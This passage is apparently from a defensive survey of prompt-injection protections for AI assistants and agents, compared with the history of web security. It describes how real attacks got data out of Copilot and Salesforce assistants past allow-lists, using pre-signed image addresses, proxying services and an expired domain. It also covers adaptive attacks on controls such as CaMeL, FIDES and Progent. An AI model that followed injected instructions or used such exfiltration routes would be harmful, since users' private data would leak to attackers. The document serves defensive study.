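GitHub used a stricter policy for Copilot Chat, its programming assistant, approving images only from GitHub's own domains. Images from elsewhere had to go through a GitHub proxy, which fetched an image only if its address carried GitHub's cryptographic signature. A model can't forge a signature, so it couldn't write private data into a new address. But anyone could get GitHub to sign addresses in advance. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher prepared a set of signed addresses and made the model choose among them, so that the order of the requests revealed text from a private project. GitHub fixed this in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. That closed the route for the data but didn't stop injections from influencing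 the assistant's advice. The researcher had also made Copilot recommend a malicious software package.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar leak in 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address with an injection in its search text. Copilot had a safeguard that turned any page code in an answer into plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested an image from Bing, which the CSP allowed. Bing's image search then fetched an outside address that contained the data. According to The Next Web, Microsoft has patched the flaw and says there is no evidence of malicious use.

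### How closely the leaks match the faults measured in CSP

| Case | What the allow-list let through | Closest fault in the CSP studies | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An approved service that fetched outside addresses | An approved host with a function that attackers can misuse | Close |
| ForcedLeak | A domain whose registration had expired | The same fault | Exact |
| CamoLeak | Signed addresses collected in advance | Reused nonces, which attackers can also collect and use later | Loose |
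| SearchLeak | An approved service that fetched outside addresses | An approved host with a function that attackers can misuse | Close |

Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass even strict policies mainly because the policies allowed hosts that attackers could misuse, and Roth and colleagues had found expired or unregistered domains on 15 sites' lists. Both results were public years before these assistants existed, so the companies were repeating known mistakes.

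The old measurements may understate the problem, because more approved hosts may be useful for getting data out than for getting past a rule about scripts. Getting past a script rule requires an approved host that returns harmful code, while getting data out requires only one that passes a request along or whose incoming requests an outsider can see. However, a list of approved image hosts can also be much shorter than a typical list for scripts.

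Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and by June 2026 researchers had found the same weakness in another approved Microsoft service. Removing one bad host does little if the approved list contains others, as the CSP survey also found. GitHub's fix was more thorough because it removed the image feature instead of a single host, but users lost images in their answers.

Some of the failures had causes other than the lists. In EchoLeak, the link filter and the part of Copilot that displayed links used different rules for what counted as a link, much as a firewall and an application can parse the end of a field differently. In SearchLeak, the safeguard worked correctly but too late. Such faults are easier to fix permanently than a long allow-list. The check has to use the same parser as the display and finish before anything appears on the screen.

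We can't estimate from four cases how often destination limits fail. Researchers publish the ones they get around, and several of these reports come from companies that sell security products. An allow-list that stopped a leak would rarely be reported. Even in these cases, the lists blocked the simplest version of the attack, in which data goes straight to the attacker's server. The researchers needed considerable skill to find another route for EchoLeak, CamoLeak and SearchLeak, but needed only $5 for ForcedLeak.

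More cases followed in the second half of 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that leaked data from Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a flaw, since patched by OpenAI, in ChatGPT's preview of web code that let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode's restrictions. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described data leaving Atlassian's assistant even though the organization had restricted web searches. On December 5, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported three more methods of attacking Copilot, together called ReLeak.

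### Who keeps the list

Salesforce's new allow-list leaves some of the upkeep to its customers. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant removes all web addresses from its output by default, and an administrator allows the ones the company needs. This is a good default, because forgetting to configure it leaves the assistant less useful but not less safe. Many CSP policies fail in a way that keeps the site working but makes it less safe.

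The difficulty starts when an administrator adds the first exceptions. Salesforce's guide uses Google Docs as its example of an address to add, and anyone can publish a document there. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with one of the detectors Geng and colleagues tested, advises Salesforce customers not to add broad entries that cover sites with user-written content, and to block images unless the customer needs them. An administrator who follows both pieces of advice has to know what each approved site does with a request, and check again when the site changes. Airbnb's engineers struggled with such a list for years.

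Asking users to confirm actions doesn't replace the list. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would require a person to confirm actions such as canceling an order or resetting a password. This is sensible protection against unwanted changes, but in ForcedLeak the data left when the browser loaded an image, which software doesn't normally treat as an action that needs approval.

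### Where output checks are strong

Output checks are strong when either the forbidden outputs or the permitted ones are few enough to list. A rule that bans all images from answers is about as strong as a software rule can be. So is a rule that an assistant may email only three named colleagues, provided the program compares complete addresses and the mail system doesn't forward the messages.

A narrow format also limits how much an attacker can learn. If an answer must be one of *n* permitted values, it can carry at most

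$$\log_2 n$$

bits of information. A true-or-false answer carries one bit, so an attacker would need at least 20 of them to learn a random six-digit login code. The same answer with a free-text explanation attached could reveal the whole code at once. A team that doesn't need the explanation should remove that field.

The right check also depends on who may see the data. Nobody outside the hotel should see its staff discount code, so the assistant can block it everywhere. But the email assistant's user is entitled to see the quarter's profit forecast. A filter that blocked the figure would keep the user from getting an answer to a legitimate question, and would still miss a reply that said "just over four million". The harm comes from sending the forecast to an outsider, so it is better to limit where the assistant can send data.

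Output checks are weakest when an answer goes to the right person in the right format but what it says is harmful. For example, a prompt injection in an email may cause an assistant to tell its user, falsely, that a supplier's bank details have changed. That answer contains no secret, link or image. A program could detect the error only if it had the supplier's real bank details. A company can compare account numbers for payments with its own records, but it has no such records for most of what an assistant writes.

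## Judging controls enforced outside the model

Controls outside the model limit what a system can do, so they don't depend on detecting an attack. For example, a false notice about a supplier's bank details does much less damage if the assistant that passes it on can't make payments. The closest web counterpart to these controls, the parameterized query, has the best reputation of any web defense.

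### Web fixes that changed the structure

A parameterized query fixes the command before the visitor's text arrives. David C explains that the database can then never interpret that text as an instruction.

A parameterized query guarantees the structure of the command but not the truth of the values. If a fraudster types a false account number into a form, the query will still store it. Placeholders can also hold only values, so a developer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by has to put that choice into the command itself and check it against an allow-list.

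Escaping was harder to make reliable because developers had to remember to do it everywhere that text enters a page. Many web frameworks now escape every value by default. This protects pages even if the developer never thinks about security, and reviewers can search the code for places where a developer has turned escaping off.

Trusted Types does something similar for scripts that build parts of a page in the browser. When a site enforces it, the browser blocks text from reaching functions that can turn it into running code unless the text has passed through a function the site has approved. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few approved functions.

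The best outcome data come from Google, whose frameworks combine these features with a nonce-based CSP. Applications built on these frameworks have almost no exploitable XSS flaws, a far better result than that of any filter in the web record. We can't tell how much each part contributed.

### Rare on websites, common in vulnerability reports

According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rarely seen in websites, after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. But Iqbal points out that XSS has ranked in the top two of MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses every year since 2020, and that SQL injection joined it there in 2025.

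Both can be true, because MITRE, a US research organization, bases its ranking on the number and severity of published vulnerability records. Each flaw adds one record, whether it is in a plug-in with 200 users or a program that runs half the world's shops. A weakness can also climb the list because others have declined. The list therefore doesn't measure what share of websites has SQL injection flaws, and David C gives no figure for "rarely". Most likely, these flaws have become unusual on well-run sites while developers keep writing them into new software.

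If a database can never run a parameter as a command, a new report of SQL injection means that somebody pasted text into a command, not that an attacker defeated a parameterized query. Similarly, in the 2021 survey of homemade XSS sanitizers, missing sanitizers were a more common problem than faulty ones.

Firewalls failed differently, because attacks got past them while they were switched on and working as designed. A company can close a gap in coverage by finding and fixing the places it missed, but using a filter in more places won't stop the attacks that get past it. The new controls around language models need to be judged both on how widely they are applied and on how well they stop attacks where they are applied.

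### CaMeL: writing the plan first

A tool call separates commands from data, which English grammar does not. It consists of the tool's name and a value for each field, such as a recipient and a message, and ordinary code can check each of these.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, comes closest to a parameterized query. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the emails about the budget and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. One model receives only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the emails, summarizes them, and sends the summary to Priya. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary but can't call any tools, and an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program.

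CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. The policy might block a payment if the account number came from an outsider's email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the split between a planning model and an isolated reading model to a 2023 proposal by Willison.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. For a company whose tasks resemble AgentDojo's, that protection would be well worth the extra tokens and the lower completion rate.

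### FIDES: labeling the data

Microsoft's FIDES doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

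$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

If Ana and Ben may read one email and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns an outsider's email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model summarize it. It can also read the text itself, but afterward FIDES treats whatever the planner proposes as untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy check blocks consequential actions that untrusted text may have influenced. The check also blocks messages to anyone who isn't on the list of permitted readers.

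Sometimes the planner needs to know only one thing about an email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because one bit can't carry a new instruction. This works well for scheduling, but it doesn't help a recruiter whose model screens CVs, because a candidate who hides instructions in a CV only wants to change the yes-or-no answer.

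In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on. The benchmark had counted three successes in that last case, but the researchers removed them after a manual review. Across all the systems they tested, they removed cases where the policy had blocked the action, where it had allowed the action, or where the attack had changed only some text. "None" therefore means that no attack broke the policy, which is valuable but close to what the design guarantees in advance.

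The costs appear in the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack, here with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple averages are about 84% without the policies, 42% with them, and 50% when text is also hidden in variables. Hiding text therefore recovered only a small part of the loss. The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where about 43% of the tasks depend on outside text to determine the next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

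### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might permit messages only to Priya. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent gets more information.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P′* is a narrowing if

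$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and a solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, can check this without any judgment by a language model. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Anything that adds permissions needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model that writes the rules still can't widen them unnoticed.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. As a harsh test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions in these runs, to represent a user who agrees to everything. The formal guarantee only prevents permissions from growing without approval, so it can't explain the low rates. They must have come largely from a language model that seldom proposed the permissions the attackers needed. When a careful person reviewed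 the rules, no attacks succeeded.

AgentDojo's tool filter, a much cruder control, does surprisingly well on the same benchmark. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools the request needs, and the filter removes the others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results on 76 tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of its ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. A team without time to build something more elaborate could reasonably start with this filter.

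### What happened when attackers adapted

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an attack disguised as a routine, already authorized step. They wanted to persuade the rule-writing model to permit it.

| | No defense | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
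| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed one is probably a weak attack. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The sample was also small, with only about 40 cases in Slack, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a change from roughly four successes per run to fewer than two.

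The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that often failed at ordinary tasks even without Progent. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. LaunchSafe is building a security product on controls of this kind, but the paper acknowledges its limits and presents the result as one preliminary data point.

Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test, using the automated attacker that had got past several detectors. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense and 7.7% with Progent. Adapting the attack to Progent did not raise its success rate above the fixed attack's. Against DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps and has a language model judge any departures, adapting raised the rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. The researchers think adaptive attacks work better on a control with a learned component. To save money, they optimized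 the attacks against a cheaper version of the models inside Progent and DRIFT, so the real rates could be higher.

CaMeL was the most effective control in that study, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Still, these controls held up far better than the detectors and spotlighting did against attackers who adapted. Nobody seems to have attacked them yet with the combined resources and human ingenuity that Nasr and colleagues used against the twelve defenses they tested.

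### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. For instance, an agent may discover at the checkout that it has to log in with a code the shop has just emailed. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

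CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models. It wrote its program from the user's request alone, so the program had no step for anything the agent discovered later. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, and DRIFT between 12% and 37%. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53%. The tool filter, which was so effective on AgentDojo, cut that to 8% because it had removed tools the agent later needed. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that doesn't count in its favor because it completed no tasks.

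Li and colleagues used a fixed attack, so their study is mainly about usefulness. Three of them also helped to design DRIFT, which did best of the four. Ma and colleagues later ran their adaptive attacker on the same tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the results averaged:

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | About 59% |
| Progent | 6.7% | About 13% |
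| DRIFT | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | About 3% |

Progent did worse on the daily-life tasks than its average suggests, completing 5% of the ordinary work and still letting through 28.5% of the attacks. A strict control can be unsafe because, if its rules are wrong, it can block legitimate work and still permit attacks.

ROPE looks like the best compromise. It tracks where each sensitive value in a tool call came from and blocks the call if a value came from an outsider instead of the user. Four of the researchers who ran this comparison also designed ROPE, so it would be worth testing the 3% figure independently before relying on it.

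Even a simple rule can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced completion of ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80% on two current models. That implies only five tasks, so the 80% is very rough. The benchmark's fixed attack had not succeeded against either model without the gateway, although the gateway did block seven tool calls that the injections had prompted.

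### Agents with a browser or a command line

These controls work best when each tool does one thing, such as sending email. But a click in a browser can open a page, place an order or delete an account, and a command line allows an even wider range of actions.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands, and tested both adaptations on five models with 200 cases for each condition. Neither measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and a full version of CaMeL might do better. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a control that tested well on well-defined office tools will protect a coding agent.

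Browser agents have had more success. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the FIDES approach to web pages. The user lists trusted websites, and those sites' operators label the parts of each page that visitors or advertisers wrote. SPIDES hides those parts from the planning model and asks for approval before any action that untrusted text may have influenced.

The researchers let the attacker dictate a model's output whenever the model had received untrusted text. Under this assumption, no attack got past SPIDES on any of five models, while two rival designs let through 4.6% to 6.8% and 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. This method tests a deterministic control better than any collection of attacks, because it measures what the control permits after the model has been completely fooled, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker's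 skill.

The result depends on correct labels, though, and the researchers built the 28 test websites themselves and labeled every element. On real websites, the operators would have to do the labeling. Widespread labeling seems unlikely to come soon, since only about a fifth of websites send a CSP more than a decade after browsers began to support it.

Two other designs are meant to work without the operators' help. INTACT, Iqbal's system that shows the model one page element at a time, identifies which company's script created each element, something browsers don't normally track. On 1,270 real pages, the standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A defense that trusted everything attributed to the site would have trusted all of those.

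In *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides which buttons and fields the task needs, seeing only the code on the path from the top of the page to each one. Attackers seldom control text on these paths. In a sample of over 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content were on one. Prismata cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent completed few tasks even without Prismata, so a more capable agent might lose more.

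### Did structure win on the web?

Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the web's history that "detection failed and structure won". This is mostly right for SQL injection, where firewalls kept missing reworded attacks while parameterized queries worked regardless of the wording.

The claim is too simple for XSS. CSP is a structural defense that the browser enforces regardless of anyone's intentions, yet most policies in the 2016 survey were too permissive to stop an attacker. Escaping is also long-established, but XSS still tops MITRE's list. Detection remains in use as well, with firewalls stopping crude attacks and protecting sites until developers can install a patch.

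Structural web defenses succeeded where they became the default and somebody maintained them. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, so even the clearest success took more than a decade. CaMeL and FIDES still need somebody to write policies or assign labels for each application. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on the AgentDyn tasks, because it would have needed extensive new policies for each area. Progent has a language model write the rules instead, but on those tasks its rules blocked much of the ordinary work.

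### What a working control still lets through

A control can work as designed and still allow harm through permitted actions. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written company policies into rules for tool calls, and the rate of executed attacks on AgentDojo fell to between zero and 1.4%, depending on the area and the model. But some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, and the agent carried out nine deletions ordered by attackers. In one case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and no policy forbade this.

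*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) presents 90 test cases in which the attacker tampers with the task in progress instead of replacing it. If a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, the payment tool has to be available, and the attacker only needs to change the account number. The paper suggests accepting each important value only from a source authorized to set it. A bill could then set the amount, but the account number would have to come from the company's own records.

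Such a control doesn't solve the problem for tasks in which outside text has to determine the action, such as working through a to-do list, because the text it treats as untrusted is also the text the user wants the assistant to follow. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area, and the usual answer is to ask the user.

Misleading text is outside the scope of all these designs. A planted review can persuade a shopping agent to choose a worse product without triggering any forbidden action, and Villa and colleagues leave fake reviews for the websites that publish them to handle. CaMeL and Progent likewise aren't designed to prevent a false summary, and the damage from one depends on what the reader does with it.

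Data can also leak through the pattern of actions. If an assistant opens a supplier's web page only when the user's bank balance is above $10,000, whoever runs the page learns from a visit that the balance is above that amount, even though no message contained it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar working leaks in their own system. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks in FIDES, because doing so would essentially mean banning every outwardly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential. These leaks are a minor worry for most companies, but they matter if the attacker can repeat the task many times.

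Wrong labels are a more practical concern. The deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled material as trusted, and so does SPIDES on sites the user has listed. If a developer forgets a label, the assistant still works normally but has a security hole, much like a site with an overly permissive CSP. Iqbal cites a test of another browser defense in which one mislabeled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defense that relied on prompting. Treating unlabeled material as untrusted would be safer, because missing labels would then break tasks and somebody would notice.

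The last safeguard is often a person's approval. In Progent's tests, only 6% of the rule changes needed it. But an assistant that makes 250 changes a day would still need 15 approvals, and if one attack arrives every 20 working days, the user will see about 300 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Shi and colleagues got their perfect score with a reviewer who would never add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients. A company can instead set Progent to refuse every expansion of permissions automatically, which was the most secure of the automatic settings. This doesn't rely on a tired user, but it also stops any legitimate task that turns out to need a permission the original request didn't suggest.

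## Judging the layers together

Every layer so far either lets some attacks through or blocks some legitimate work, so most companies use several. A supplier may quote one low attack success rate for the whole stack. How far a buyer can trust that rate depends mainly on whether the attacks that get past one layer also get past the next.

### What a second layer adds

For two layers that each let through 10% of attacks, independent failures give a combined rate of 1%, but independence isn't the best possible case. If the layers pass shares *a* and *b* of a fixed set of attacks, the share *J* that gets past both must satisfy

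$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le J \le \min(a, b).$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, *J* can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 0% if every message vague enough to escape the detector was also too vague for the model to act on.

When both layers have the same pass rate *p*, a correlation *ρ* describes how much their failures overlap:

$$J = p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p).$$

A correlation of 0 means independent failures and 1 means identical ones.

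| Each layer alone lets through | Both together, *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the combined rate for the 10% layers, but multiplies it by eleven for the 1% layers. A supplier who multiplies two very low rates together is therefore assuming that the layers fail independently, and even a slight correlation would make the result far too low.

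Even layers that work in completely different ways are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 90 of 100 attacks are crude and 10 are skilled, and that each layer lets through 2% of the crude ones and 82% of the skilled ones. Each layer alone then lets through 10 attacks. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about seven attacks get past both, and nearly all of those are skilled.

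Revealing which layer blocked a message also helps the attacker. If one message in 100 gets past the detector and, independently, one in 100 succeeds against the model, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the attacker also learns which layer stopped each message, and can work on each layer separately, about 200 attempts may be enough. An application should therefore give the same reply whichever layer blocked a message.

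Independence has the opposite effect on false alarms. Here are two detectors that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 5% of clean emails, with independent errors:

| Rule for blocking an email | Attacks missed | Clean emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% |
| Block if either flags it | 1% | 9.75% |
| Block only if both flag it | 19% | 0.25% |

The usual stack follows the middle rule. Because the detectors make different mistakes, it catches more attacks but also blocks more clean email.

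### How to read a published stack result

A reader needs the rate at which attacks get through each layer alone and through the full stack, all measured on the same attacks. If two layers each pass 10% of attacks and the stack passes 4%, the second layer passed 40% of the attacks that the first missed, compared with 10% of all the attacks. The correlation between the two layers' misses is about one third. The second layer is still useful, but much less than its separate test suggests.

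Published results often lack one of these rates. In the human test by Guo and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 11.7% of assignments against the retrained model and 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked the answers. The checker let through roughly 61% of the attacks that would have beaten the model. Without the rate for the checker alone, we can't tell whether the checker is weak or makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

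The bounds apply to a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker writes new ones for the stack. The layers can also interfere with one another. Guo and colleagues found that some additions to the prompt made their retrained model less robust, so a stack can do worse than its best layer alone.

### React2Shell, a live test of two web layers

React2Shell was a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that let outsiders run their own code on a server without logging in. Vercel maintains Next.js, one of the affected frameworks, and hosts customers' sites behind its own firewall. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) says the company added firewall rules for all customers before the flaw became public in December 2025. It then offered $25,000 or $50,000, depending on severity, to anyone who could get past its protections.

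*Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (December 19, 2025) reports that Vercel worked with 116 researchers, paid out more than $1 million and shipped 20 firewall updates in 48 hours. Over the same weeks, the firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts against sites running vulnerable versions, including 2.3 million in one day.

CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports 20 distinct bypasses at $50,000 each. One of the two people who found the flaw writes on sylvie.fyi that there were 23 paid bypasses. At that price, 20 bypasses would cost exactly $1 million and 23 would cost $1.15 million, so "more than $1 million" fits the higher count slightly better.

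Dividing the 20 bypasses by the 6 million blocked attempts would give a tiny but meaningless failure rate. Most of the 6 million were probably automated copies of known attacks, and nearly 200 working exploits were public by mid-December, according to CyberScoop. The 20 bypasses came from skilled people seeking a large reward, and each one could have worked many times. The firewall did well in what amounts to a huge static test, but people who adapted their attacks to it kept finding holes that Vercel then had to close.

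Vercel had a second layer in its runtime, the software that executes a site's code. Malte Ubl of Vercel, posting as cramforce, explained that this layer removed the route to running an attacker's code altogether. It doesn't need to recognize a hostile request, so wording that gets past the firewall gives the attacker no particular advantage against it.

The two layers together gave Vercel a way to measure the firewall. Any attack that the runtime stops must already have got past the firewall. If the firewall blocks *F* attacks, the runtime stops *R*, and *U* get past both, then

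$$\text{observed miss rate} = \frac{R}{F + R}, \qquad \text{true miss rate} = \frac{R + U}{F + R + U}.$$

The company can count *F* and *R* but not *U*, so the observed miss rate is a lower bound. For example, if a firewall blocked 950 attacks and the runtime stopped another 45, the observed miss rate would be 4.5%. If five more got past both, the true rate would be 5%. The gap should be small when the second layer is structural, as Vercel's was. It could be large if both layers were filters with similar rules, because they would miss the same attacks and record none of them.

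Vercel concluded from this data that the firewall was "extraordinarily effective", and Ubl called it "very effective", but neither announcement included a miss rate. Vercel sells the firewall and the hosting, so it has an interest in that verdict. To check that verdict, an outsider would need the number of attacks the runtime stopped, the dates it ran and the share of sites it covered.

The dates matter because accounts of the second layer conflict. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, claimed that customers were protected even if an attacker bypassed the firewall. The account on sylvie.fyi reports no such protection on a Vercel-hosted site soon after the disclosure. Both could be right if they refer to different days, since a Vercel engineer, jrsyo, described a migration that replaced the runtime on a vast number of old deployments, which would have taken time. Vercel also told customers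 in its bulletin to change the passwords and keys of any application that was online and unpatched on the afternoon of December 4. The runtime's data can't include attacks that got past the firewall before the runtime protection was in place.

Neither layer replaced the patch, and Vercel told customers so from the start. A year later, Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reported that attackers were still using the flaw and had hit more than 400 organizations. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a later batch of flaws, several of which the company's firewall can't block.

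A team running an email assistant can use Vercel's method of measurement. When a recipient check blocks a message to an unknown address, the team can look at why the model proposed it. Some of these messages will be legitimate user requests. The rest are injections that got past the detector, the spotlighting and the model's training, so they are the most useful attacks the team could collect.

### One weakness that defeated several web layers

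Vercel's layers failed in different ways, or at least could be expected to. *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* (2017), by Sebastian Lekies and colleagues, documents layers that failed in the same way. It examines four kinds of protection against XSS: web application firewalls, browser filters, sanitizers and CSP. These sit in different places and come from different suppliers, so a site using all four would seem to have four separate chances to stop an attack.

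All four protections mostly looked for script in the attacker's text or tried to stop that script from running. But many modern sites contain trusted code that reads ordinary page elements and acts on their contents. An attacker can supply an element that contains no script, and the site's own code turns it into a running command. Lekies and colleagues found usable code of this kind in nearly all of the 16 frameworks and libraries they studied, and on about a fifth of the domains they examined among the 5,000 most popular. Attackers could use this approach to get around every kind of protection, though not every kind with every framework.

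The protections relied on the same false assumption that hostile text looks like script and a site's own code is safe. Testing each one against ordinary XSS would not have revealed this. A buyer comparing layers should therefore ask what assumptions each one relies on, as well as who made it and where it runs.

The LivePI benchmark provides a close parallel for prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues put attacks into group chats that included their agent, and all 15 succeeded against each of the five models. The agent's software had passed messages from other group members to the model under the same label as messages from the user. Spotlighting, a trained ranking of instructions and a system that tracks trusted data would all fail together if they relied on that label, because each would treat other group members' messages as the user's.

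### What the tests of prompt injection stacks found

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports an ablation from Swept AI's test of secrets in a system prompt, meaning a run with one part removed to see what it contributed. With the output filter removed and the other five defenses in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored only 0.10, too low to include even one exact secret. Used alone, each of those five defenses had eventually allowed a leak scoring 0.9 or more.

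This is the best published sign that stacking weak defenses helps, and the paper describes them as limiting the severity of a leak. But even complete overlap between the defenses could produce this result with a little luck. The strongest single defense, repetition, broke at round 277, after about 2,770 attacks. If its failure rate was one in 2,770 and the other four defenses added nothing, the stack would suffer an average of about 1.8 serious breaches in 5,000 attacks, and would get through all 5,000 without one about 16% of the time.

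At the other extreme, multiplying the five apparent failure rates gives about one serious breach in a million billion attacks, which is not credible either. Both calculations are very rough because each rate comes from one campaign against an attacker that was learning as it went. Several longer campaigns would narrow the range, especially if the researchers also tested the defenses in pairs.

Nasr and colleagues state that stacking detectors did not help against their adaptive attacks, but they offer little measurement to support this. Their results for single detectors allow a partial check. On AgentDojo, their search attack beat PIGuard in 71% of cases and MELON in 89%, so the two sets of cases must overlap in at least 60% of all cases. In those cases each detector fell to an attack run against it separately, which doesn't show how often a single message could beat both. If the successful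 messages all resemble routine office notes, one message may usually be enough, but a published test of detector pairs would settle the question.

Defenses combined better in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports attack success rates of 94.6% with training alone, 10.8% with only a warning after the untrusted text, and 6.2% with both. If nearly every attack works on an undefended model, two independent defenses with those individual rates would together let through about 10.2% of attacks. The rates come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but a combined rate below that of independent defenses is plausible. Training may make the model more likely to follow the warning, in which case the defenses strengthen each other.

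### LLMail-Inject and the attacker's trade-off

The largest public test of layered defenses is LLMail-Inject, the email contest whose budget question appeared earlier. In two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. Some levels combined spotlighting with three detectors: Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a language model judge, and TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that outside text has changed its task. To succeed on those levels, an attack had to get past every defense at once.

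Abdelnabi and colleagues report that stacking defenses significantly reduced the attacks' success rate. Another of their findings helps explain why. Attacks that the detectors caught were much more likely to have made the model call the email tool than attacks that the detectors missed. A message disguised as office chat escapes a detector that would catch a blunt order, but it more often fails to get the email sent. The detector and the model therefore tend to fail on different attacks, which is better for the defender than if their failures were independent.

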